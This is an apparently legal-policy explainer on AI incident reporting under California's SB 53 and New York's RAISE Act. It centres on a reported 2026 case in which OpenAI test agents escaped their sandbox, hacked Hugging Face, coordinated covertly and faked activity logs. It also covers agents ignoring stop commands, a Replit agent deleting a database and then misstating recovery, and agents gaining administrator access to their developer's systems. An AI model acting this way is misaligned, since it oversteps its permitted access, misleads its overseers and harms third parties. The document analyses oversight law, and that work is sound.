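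## Did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Cal OES, the California office that collects incident reports, said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Three of the four reporting categories clearly did not apply, because the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether the deception category applied, and evidence that came out after Cal OES gave its answer adds to the uncertainty.

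### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to attack another company.

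The agents took about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and others on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

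Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report in late August, but OpenAI had set limits on their work. They could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been.

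### The state's answer

At an August 10 hearing held by two California Assembly committees, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. Snow did not give a number. He said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the state knew about the attack because of voluntary public disclosure.

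Snow did not say which threshold he meant. The word fits the catastrophe category, which has thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, but not the deception category, which has no minimum for either. The hearing's background paper left out the deception category, describing reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan also discussed only the casualty and damage figures, and she applied them to loss of control, for which a single injury is enough. Cal OES may have analyzed the deception category privately, but Snow did not mention it in his testimony. Nor did the office mention it in its later statement to Mission Local, where it said only that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

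OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, would not give the incident a legal classification until the company had finished investigating. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident by July 21, its report was due by August 5, five days before the hearing.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category requires a model to use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task. No public information at that point showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

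That matters because getting past a restriction is not always deceptive. A burglar who forces a window deceives no one, unlike one who shows a guard a false badge. The agents' route to the internet looks more like forcing a window.

METR's report later supplied some evidence of concealment. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are the stronger evidence because a developer relies on logs to find out what its agents did. OpenAI could argue that the agents faked them to make their test results look honest, not to defeat its monitoring. But faking a log to hide how an agent got its answer may also hide a break-in from the people checking the log.

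Snow testified about two weeks before METR published these findings, so his answer may not have taken them into account. The findings could also affect California's 15-day deadline, because a developer might discover a break-in well before it learns that its agents concealed it. The developer could then argue that the 15 days started only when it discovered the deception.

### Was the test designed to elicit deception?

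The deception category leaves out anything a model does in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

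The wording favors Arnold and Llerena's reading. "This behavior" refers to a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and a hacking test is not necessarily designed to produce that. If lawmakers had wanted to exclude everything that happens during a safety test, they could have stopped at "outside the context of an evaluation."

KQED's reading has some merit, because hacking often involves deception, such as using a stolen password to pose as an employee, and OpenAI had removed the filters that would have discouraged it. But the test did not encourage the agents to deceive OpenAI's staff about what they had done, even if it encouraged them to deceive the computer systems they were attacking.

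An earlier test at Anthropic fits the exception better. KQED reported that in April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. If the model had used deception to get past Anthropic's monitoring and escape, the exception would probably have applied, because escaping was the point of the test. The model then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. Whether the exception would also cover deception at that stage depends on how broadly a court reads "this behavior".

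The exception applies only to the deception category. Mission Local applied it too broadly by describing SB 53's reportable incidents in general as happening outside an evaluation. If OpenAI had lost control of an agent during the same hacking test and the agent had injured someone, the company would have had to report the incident.

### Did the attack show a greater risk of catastrophe?

The deception must also occur in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met this requirement. They accepted that a model able to hack on its own can do more damage, but noted that the same is true of most improvements in AI models. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition of catastrophic risk.

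The state could reasonably reply that a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, and that Snow testified no human directed this one. It could also cite the concealment, because if hundreds of agents could coordinate without OpenAI stopping them, the company's monitoring might also miss preparations for an attack on a hospital network or a power company.

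The answer depends largely on what the risk is compared with, which SB 53 does not specify. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during controlled testing. OpenAI could therefore say that the July attack revealed little new about what AI models can do. The state could respond that the April tests showed what a model could do when asked, while the agents in July attacked a company without being told to.

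Based on the evidence now public, the agents probably deceived OpenAI, and the evaluation exception probably does not apply. It remains doubtful that catastrophic risk increased, so Snow's conclusion is defensible even though he did not explain it. A cautious developer might still have filed a report. Arnold and Llerena note that a report requires little more than the date and a short summary, while wrongly failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

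A report that short would have given the state much less information than OpenAI's public statements did. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what SB 53 would produce.

### Would New York's law have required a report?

The RAISE Act was not yet in force in July 2026, so it did not require a report. If it had been, the result would probably have been the same as under SB 53, because the two laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. The main practical difference is that OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack if it had qualified, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

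New York might have had a slightly weaker case than California on an unclear phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the RAISE Act lacks SB 53's instruction to interpret the law liberally. The RAISE Act also requires a link between the model and New York. GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly have met that test because it was publicly available. The unreleased model would have met it only if OpenAI had developed or run it partly in New York. An attack on a New York company would not necessarily have been enough.

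### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, and disclosed the cases on July 30.

These cases are further from the deception category than OpenAI's. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told the Assembly hearing that Claude had not broken out of anything. An outside company running the tests for Anthropic had left an internet connection open, while Claude's instructions said it had no internet access. The organizations Claude broke into had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test. A model that attacks the wrong company in these circumstances has made a serious mistake, but it has not obviously deceived its developer.

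Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she was using the term in its statutory sense, Anthropic would have had no duty to report an incident involving only that model, even if someone had been injured. The outside company's open connection made the attacks possible, but it had no duty to report them under SB 53 either, because the act does not require evaluators to report incidents.

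Snow said that AI systems from Meta had also gained unauthorized access to the systems of real businesses. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Mission Local reported that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and that SB 53 did not cover that incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta.

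These incidents became public through company announcements and journalism, so they do not show how common such attacks are. When KQED published its article in July, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed nothing similar. KQED pointed out that these companies could still have had incidents to disclose, and Meta's incident later became public.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

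The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights a further accusation, that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

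The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these losses of control, since the complaint's introduction mentions no deaths or injuries. The state got the figure through the attorney general's investigation, not from the incident reports SB 53 requires.

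One of the other alleged attacks may be closer to the deception category than the attack on Hugging Face, because its target was the developer itself. The complaint says that groups of agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state would still need evidence that the agents used deception, and not just technical skill, to get in.

The suit is based partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims public nuisance, which is roughly conduct that harms or endangers many people at once. A public authority can ask a court to stop a public nuisance. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

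The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, and the introduction does not accuse OpenAI of failing to file an incident report. SB 53 could still matter to the case because a claim of an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its own policies, which resembles the conduct covered by SB 53's rules on false statements and on complying with a published framework. Breaking an internal policy would violate SB 53 only if the policy were part of that framework.

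The penalties also differ. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each user OpenAI had misled as a violation. The state is also asking for an order to stop the practices and for the return of money that people and organizations lost because of them.

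OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes, it said it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The suit matters to agent builders because its claims are not limited to frontier developers. If Tiller sold an agent without proper monitoring and the agent attacked companies in California, the state could try the same two claims against Tiller, even though Tiller has no duties under SB 53.

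### If a customer's agent had done the same thing

Suppose Dorsey's agent, which runs on Larkfield's frontier model, spends four days breaking into another company's servers to find a rival's freight prices. It hides the break-in by faking the logs that Tiller keeps. As in the Hugging Face attack, nobody is hurt and the damage is well below $1 billion.

| Question | OpenAI's test agents | Dorsey's agent |
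|---|---|---|
| Whom did the agent deceive? | Probably OpenAI, the model's developer | Tiller and perhaps Dorsey, but not Larkfield |
| Does the exception for evaluations apply? | Probably not, but this is disputed | No, because it was a real job |
| Could the developer's summaries of internal-use risk cover the attack? | Yes, if OpenAI assessed that risk | No, because this is not Larkfield's internal use |
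| Who has the records? | OpenAI | Larkfield, Tiller and Dorsey may each have some |

Dorsey's case is closer to being reportable than OpenAI's only on the evaluation exception, and that difference matters only if the agent also deceived Larkfield. Larkfield would therefore have even less reason to report the attack than OpenAI had in July.

The state would also lose the developer's summaries of internal-use risk, another possible source of information. OpenAI's tests were internal use, so if OpenAI assessed the tests' risk of leading to a catastrophe, the state should receive a summary of that assessment even though no incident report was due.

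Larkfield might not know about the attack. OpenAI ran its agents on its own systems and, according to the complaint, still learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. Dorsey's victim might trace the attack to Dorsey without finding out whose model the agent used. Neither law requires Dorsey or Tiller to tell Larkfield.

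## What must a model's developer do when a customer's agent causes harm?

A frontier developer must report the harm to the state if it amounts to a critical safety incident, even if a customer was running the agent. Most harm done by customers' agents is not that serious. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and neither act requires the customer to tell the developer. Neither act then requires the developer to fix the model or pay the victim.

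### Why a customer's agent counts

In both states, a frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". That wording ties the duty to the model, regardless of who is running it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, uses the equally broad "involving" instead.

Other parts of the texts support this reading. Incident reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, which would be pointless if only internal incidents counted. The California Legislature also found in SB 53 that incident reporting helps to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI.

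The duty to report also doesn't depend on fault. If Tiller switched off a safety check that Larkfield had told it to keep, and the agent then escaped control and injured someone, Larkfield would still have to report the incident.

Some agents use several models. Suppose Tiller's agent plans its work with Larkfield's model and reads invoices with a rival's frontier model. If the agent gets out of control and hurts someone, both developers may have to report the incident. The rival could argue that the incident doesn't pertain to its model, which only read an invoice correctly. The acts don't specify how closely an incident must be connected to a model.

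An injury in Buffalo can require a report to both California and New York, because SB 53 has no territorial limit like the RAISE Act's. California lawmakers meant SB 53 to reach beyond the state's borders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### When the deadline starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define "discovering". A developer may learn of an event well before it learns the fact that makes the event reportable. Suppose the developer Larkfield hears on March 1 that a forklift run by a customer's agent has broken a man's foot, and hears on March 11 that the agent had ignored an order to stop. Because the event looked like an ordinary accident until March 11, Larkfield could reasonably count from that date, making its report due on March 26.

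That date would be much harder to justify if Larkfield had known all the facts on March 1 and its lawyers had spent ten days deciding whether those facts amounted to a loss of control, because the lawyers would have discovered nothing new about the event.

It is also unclear whether a developer "discovers" something that it should have noticed but didn't. Under federal health privacy rules, a hospital is considered to have discovered a data breach on the day it would have known of it through reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such provision. A court could treat the omission as deliberate, or it could rely on the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally and decide that a careless developer discovers a problem on the day it should have noticed it.

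New York leaves less room for delay because its 72-hour deadline runs from a "determination" that an incident occurred or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one did. The test of belief is objective, so a developer that has the facts cannot extend the deadline by declining to conclude that there was an incident. If Larkfield's lawyers spent ten days considering facts that already met this test, the report would be a week late.

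The earlier of the two starting points should count, because a developer that could choose the later one could postpone a report forever by never making a determination. A developer might still argue that the word "or" gives it that choice.

Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a support clerk at Larkfield reads a full account of the accident on Monday morning and forwards it to the safety team on Friday, New York could argue that the deadline passed on Thursday. News of an accident may well arrive through the contact channel that the developer must publish.

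### Emergencies

Both acts require a developer to alert an authority to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours of discovering the risk. Neither act makes clear whether this alert replaces the ordinary report, so making both is safer.

The 24-hour rule may apply later than expected, because it covers only risks from an existing critical safety incident. Every category of incident except deception of the developer requires that harm has already happened. Suppose Larkfield's staff see a customer's agent take over the valves at a chemical plant and ignore orders to stop. If nobody is hurt yet, neither law clearly requires Larkfield to alert anyone. If a worker then suffers burns and the agent is still opening valves, the 24-hour rule applies.

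California could argue that such a narrow reading defeats the purpose of an emergency rule. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* makes a similar but broader criticism, that developers have no obligation to act on a likely danger until harm has occurred. A sensible company would call the plant and the emergency services even if the law didn't require it.

### Can a developer avoid the duty by not looking?

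Neither act expressly requires Larkfield to watch its customers' agents. Tiller and Dorsey also do not have to tell Larkfield about harm. Some older laws do require companies to notify each other of problems. For example, California's data breach law requires a company that stores personal data belonging to another business to notify that business immediately after discovering a breach. SB 53 has no equivalent for agents. Larkfield could create such a duty by contract, for example by requiring Tiller to report any injury within a day, but Tiller would owe that notice to Larkfield, not to the state.

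Developers can be slow to notice problems even in their own tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, California's 15-day reporting period would have started only in late September. A developer may take even longer to learn what an agent did inside a customer's business.

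Suppose Larkfield decides that it would rather not know. If it simply never sets up a system for spotting accidents, it will discover few of them, and it probably won't breach the reporting duty by missing the rest. (It could still break a promise in its own published framework.)

A developer's position is much weaker if it has been warned. Suppose a hospital sends three letters headed "Patient injured by your model", and a manager tells staff not to open them. American courts often treat such willful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manager's order would seem to meet both conditions. A state court would still have to agree to apply this doctrine to a reporting deadline. That may be easier in California,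 because New York's phrase "learning facts" suggests that the developer must actually have learned something, and the RAISE Act does not tell courts to read it liberally.

A developer's employees can also disclose unreported incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An employee who saw the unopened letters could therefore take them to California's attorney general.

A developer that monitors its customers closely will discover more incidents and have to file more reports. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. Developers also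 have other reasons to monitor their customers, such as catching criminals and avoiding lawsuits.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

When Larkfield hosts the model, it can log what passes through its servers, scan the log for signs of trouble and suspend the customer's account. But the log contains only what the scaffold sends and the model's replies. It might contain an instruction to move forklift 7 to bay 3 and a message that the move is complete, but nothing to indicate that the forklift hit someone on the way.

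If Larkfield's software flags a conversation that no employee has read, Larkfield probably doesn't yet know the facts in it. That becomes harder to argue if flags about possible injuries sit unread for weeks. Larkfield may also have no record to read, because some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their text, and others reach the model through a cloud company that holds the records itself.

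When a customer downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, Larkfield cannot see what the agent does or switch it off. Larkfield has the same reporting duty, because an incident can still pertain to its model, but it will have to learn about the incident from the customer, the victim, the police or the news.

Matias and Zhang give this as a reason to spread incident reporting across the whole supply chain, which would cover companies like Tiller and Dorsey. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, investigators might not know at first which model it used. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source.

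If the customer has also modified the downloaded model, Larkfield could argue that the result is no longer one of "its" frontier models. That argument would be unconvincing after $12,000 of fine-tuning, which leaves almost all of Larkfield's training in place. It would be more plausible if the customer had done most of the training. Larkfield may be unable to tell how much the customer changed, but it doesn't have to explain this in a report.

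### What a report contains

A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. For the forklift accident, Larkfield could write:

> On March 1, 2027, an AI agent that a customer runs on our model kept moving a forklift after a supervisor ordered it to stop. The forklift broke a man's foot. This was a loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury. The incident was not associated with our internal use of the model.

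Larkfield's report appears to include everything the acts require. It leaves out Tiller's and Dorsey's names, the version of the model, why the agent kept going, and whether the same thing could happen at other warehouses. Larkfield may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. According to Hoefer, voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 goes further by recommending that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The guidance covers the training and evaluation of agents, so it wouldn't help much in Dorsey's forklift case.

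Both states exempt reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or an injured worker cannot get one through a records request. The states can still share reports with other government bodies, and the exemptions don't expressly stop a court from ordering Larkfield to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. Hoefer warns that a candid report could be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to show what a company knew and when.

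### Reports from agent companies and the public

On its web page, Cal OES invites the public to submit reports confidentially through the same portal that developers use. Tiller, Dorsey and the man with the broken foot could each file a report there or in New York.

Dorsey may struggle to answer the form's question about why the incident qualifies, because it may not know which model its agent uses, let alone whether the developer trained that model with more than 10^26 operations. Tiller will know the model but may hesitate to put its own mistakes in writing.

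A public report doesn't by itself start Larkfield's deadline, because Larkfield may not know about the report. If an official then calls Larkfield and describes the accident in enough detail, the deadline runs from that call. An agent company that wants the developer to report should therefore write to the developer as well as to the state.

### No duty to fix, recall or compensate

After filing, Larkfield can keep offering the same model to the same customers. Neither act requires it to fix the fault, withdraw the model, warn other customers or pay the victim. An earlier version of SB 53 dealt with developers' ability to shut down a model in a critical incident, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that part as "a disclosure requirement only". The committee contrasted the bill with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep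 the ability to shut a model down. The final text of SB 53 doesn't mention shutdown.

Other demands on developers are broader. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. California may also add to its own law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, recommends requiring shutdown plans and letting the state order a shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not yet law.

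The victim's best route to compensation is usually an ordinary lawsuit, for example for negligence.

### Blaming someone else

A clause in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act preserves a developer's ability to blame "another person, entity, or factor", but Larkfield would still need evidence that, for example, Tiller had built a faulty stop button. The clause also doesn't excuse Larkfield from filing a report or transfer that duty to Tiller, because the duty doesn't depend on fault. It may make reporting a little less risky, since Larkfield can report a loss of control of its model and later argue that Tiller caused it.

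The argument could be worth a lot of money in a negligence case. Suppose the man with the broken foot is a visiting truck driver, and a New York jury awards him $800,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $1.2 million for pain. The jury finds Tiller 50% responsible, Dorsey 30% and Larkfield 20%. In New York, a defendant that is no more than 50% responsible generally owes only its own share of the damages for pain, so Larkfield would owe $240,000 of them. The driver could still collect the full $800,000 for medical bills and lost wages from Larkfield, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. If Larkfield persuaded the jury that it was only 10% responsible, it would save $120,000 on the damages for pain alone.

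SB 53 has no matching clause, but it doesn't limit existing rights, so Larkfield could make a similar argument in California. It could not, however, argue in its defense that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars that defense for a defendant that developed, modified or used the system.

### Four cases

Suppose each of these events happens in March 2027, when both acts are in force. In every case, the agent runs in New York on a frontier model that Larkfield hosts. The model has not deceived Larkfield, and nobody has stolen the model's weights.

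| What happens | Critical safety incident? | Who must report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer database worth $3 million | No | Nobody |
| An agent ignores a stop command and injures one person | Yes, if control of the model failed | Larkfield: 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California |
| A criminal uses the model for an automated cyberattack and steals $20 million | No | Nobody |
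| An agent causes a $1.2 billion outage | Only if enough of the loss is property damage and the agent's conduct qualifies | If so, Larkfield: 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California |

The company that built or used the agent has no duties to the states under either act in any of these cases, though it may have duties under other laws and contracts.

#### Deleted data

Dorsey's agent is told to tidy up old shipping records and deletes the live database instead. Nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion, so Larkfield does not have to report the incident, even if Dorsey had told the agent not to touch that database. Dorsey may have a claim against Tiller, depending on their contract.

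A similar incident happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Neither law was in force at the time, and neither would have required a report if it had been. The agent's false answer misled a user, whereas the deception category covers only deception of the model's developer.

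#### An injury after a stop command

Suppose Dorsey opens a small warehouse where Tiller's agent directs the forklifts. On Monday, March 1, a supervisor orders the agent to stop. It keeps going, and a forklift breaks a visiting driver's foot.

The outcome could depend on how the stop command worked. A well-built stop button makes the scaffold stop carrying out the model's commands, so the model can't keep the forklift moving. If a button of this kind was broken, Larkfield could argue that Tiller's software failed and nobody lost control of the *model*. But some products only add the word "stop" to the model's input. If the model received that message and kept issuing commands to move the forklift, this is very probably a loss of control causing bodily injury.

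Dorsey tells Tiller about the accident on Wednesday, March 3. Tiller examines its logs and sends them to Larkfield at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, March 9. If a Larkfield employee reads them at once, Larkfield's New York report is due by 10 a.m. on Friday, March 12, and its California report by March 24. If the forklifts were still moving out of control, Larkfield would also have to alert an authority by 10 a.m. on March 10. Neither Tiller nor Dorsey has broken either act by letting eight days pass. If the injured person had been a Dorsey employee and had been admitted to a hospital, federal workplace safety rules would have required Dorsey to report it within 24 hours.

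In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw began deleting her email. It ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. An event like this isn't reportable under the loss-of-control category because nobody was injured.

#### A criminal's cyberattack

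A criminal opens an account with Larkfield under a false name, writes a scaffold and tells the model that it is testing companies' security with their permission. The agent breaks into 30 companies and steals $20 million. The loss is too small to count as a catastrophe. The criminal deceived Larkfield, but the model didn't, so the deception category doesn't apply either.

The result could be the same even if people died. If the criminal aimed the agent at a hospital and the attack killed ten patients, the toll would be below the catastrophe threshold of more than 50 casualties. It would also be hard to call the attack a loss of control, because the agent did what its user wanted. A state could argue that Larkfield lost control of its model when the criminal got around its safeguards, but that reading would make almost any misuse that injured someone a loss of control and leave the term with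 little meaning.

Whether an attack that did more than $1 billion in property damage qualifies would depend on how closely the criminal supervised the agent. If the criminal started the agent and left it to run unsupervised, the attack probably qualifies.

Anthropic described a campaign of this kind in November 2025. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers posed as a security firm carrying out legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The company banned the accounts and notified affected organizations and the authorities.

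SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the campaign, because Anthropic described no injuries and no losses near $1 billion. Those four to six decisions would also have supported an argument that the campaign had meaningful human oversight. The case differs from the example in that Anthropic had made both the model and the scaffold.

#### A $1.2 billion outage

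Suppose a large grocery chain uses Tiller's agent to manage the computers that run its refrigerated warehouses. The agent shuts the computers down, and the chain estimates its losses at $1.2 billion. Whether Larkfield must report this depends on what the chain lost and how the agent came to shut the computers down.

If $700 million of the total is lost sales and $500 million is spoiled food, the property damage is probably only $500 million, which is too little. If the spoiled food and damaged equipment total $1.1 billion, the loss is large enough, but the agent's conduct must also qualify. It would qualify if the agent got around a block that the chain had put in place, because the agent would have evaded its user's control, but not if the agent had permission to restart the computers and made a mistake. The risk must also have been foreseeable, which Larkfield could hardly deny if its own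 tests had shown the model removing such blocks.

The deadlines could be hard to calculate. Larkfield might read about the outage on March 1, learn on March 5 that the agent had removed a block, and receive the first reliable estimate of property damage on Friday, March 19. If it had no earlier reason to believe that the damage exceeded $1 billion, its New York report would be due on Monday, March 22, and its California report on April 3. New York could argue for an earlier date if news reports had already made a loss of that size likely. If the loss of control injured even one person, Larkfield would have to report by the deadlines for that injury, whatever the amount of damage.

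There is no well-documented case of an AI agent causing an outage this large, but ordinary software has caused one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused billions of dollars in losses, much of it from interrupted business.

### Has any developer filed a report?

No developer or state office appears to have publicly confirmed a critical safety incident report under SB 53. Cal OES gave no number when a lawmaker asked for one in August 2026. Two Assembly committees held another hearing on SB 53's results on October 27, but Leathley's (2026) account of it, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, doesn't mention a count of reports.

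The public has learned about recent incidents in other ways. GovAI lists independent research, as well as disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators, and companies that agents had broken into. OpenAI has published six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Some of the loss-of-control incidents alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI involved access to personal information, according to Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026). A privacy breach alone doesn't fit any of SB 53's four categories.

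Companies have also reported incidents to governments other than the states. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face attack. Hoefer reports that Anthropic told the US government about a model that had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during testing.

California keeps incident reports confidential, so developers may have filed some without public confirmation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. New York's first summary will follow in 2028. Each incident report notes whether the incident involved internal use, so California could show how many incidents came from customers'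 agents, but SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include that number.

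## Do developers' published safety frameworks cover their customers' agents?

The frameworks partly cover customers' agents. A large frontier developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from the models the developer deploys, and customers' agents can create that risk. But the acts let each developer decide what to promise. OpenAI's framework, for example, contains no specific promise about the scaffolds that customers write. If a developer breaks a promise about customers' agents, the state can penalize the developer but not the customer.

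### How a promise becomes enforceable

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own 2023 work and lists twelve companies that have published one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act made it a legal duty for large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Neither act specifies which tests a developer must run or how closely it must watch its customers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address each one.

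*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts SB 53 with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others. The firm writes that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability". A developer can still take on a duty concerning its customers by including one in its framework.

Suppose Larkfield's framework contains this sentence: "When we detect a customer's agent breaking into a computer system, we suspend the account within 24 hours." Dorsey's agent then breaks into a trucking company's booking system, and Larkfield's staff see the alert but do nothing for a week. The break-in is far too small to be a critical safety incident, so Larkfield doesn't have to report it. But Larkfield has failed to comply with its own framework, which exposes it to the main penalty in both states,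 though none of that money would go to the trucking company.

Larkfield could argue that the broken promise was not legally part of its framework. Both acts define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a stolen delivery slot is not such a risk. The state could answer that stopping small intrusions is one way to prevent large ones, and that Larkfield chose to put the promise in its framework document.

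Such promises can still affect Tiller through its contract with Larkfield. To keep them, Larkfield might require every customer to store logs for a year or to have a person approve certain actions. If Tiller ignored those terms, Larkfield could close its account or sue.

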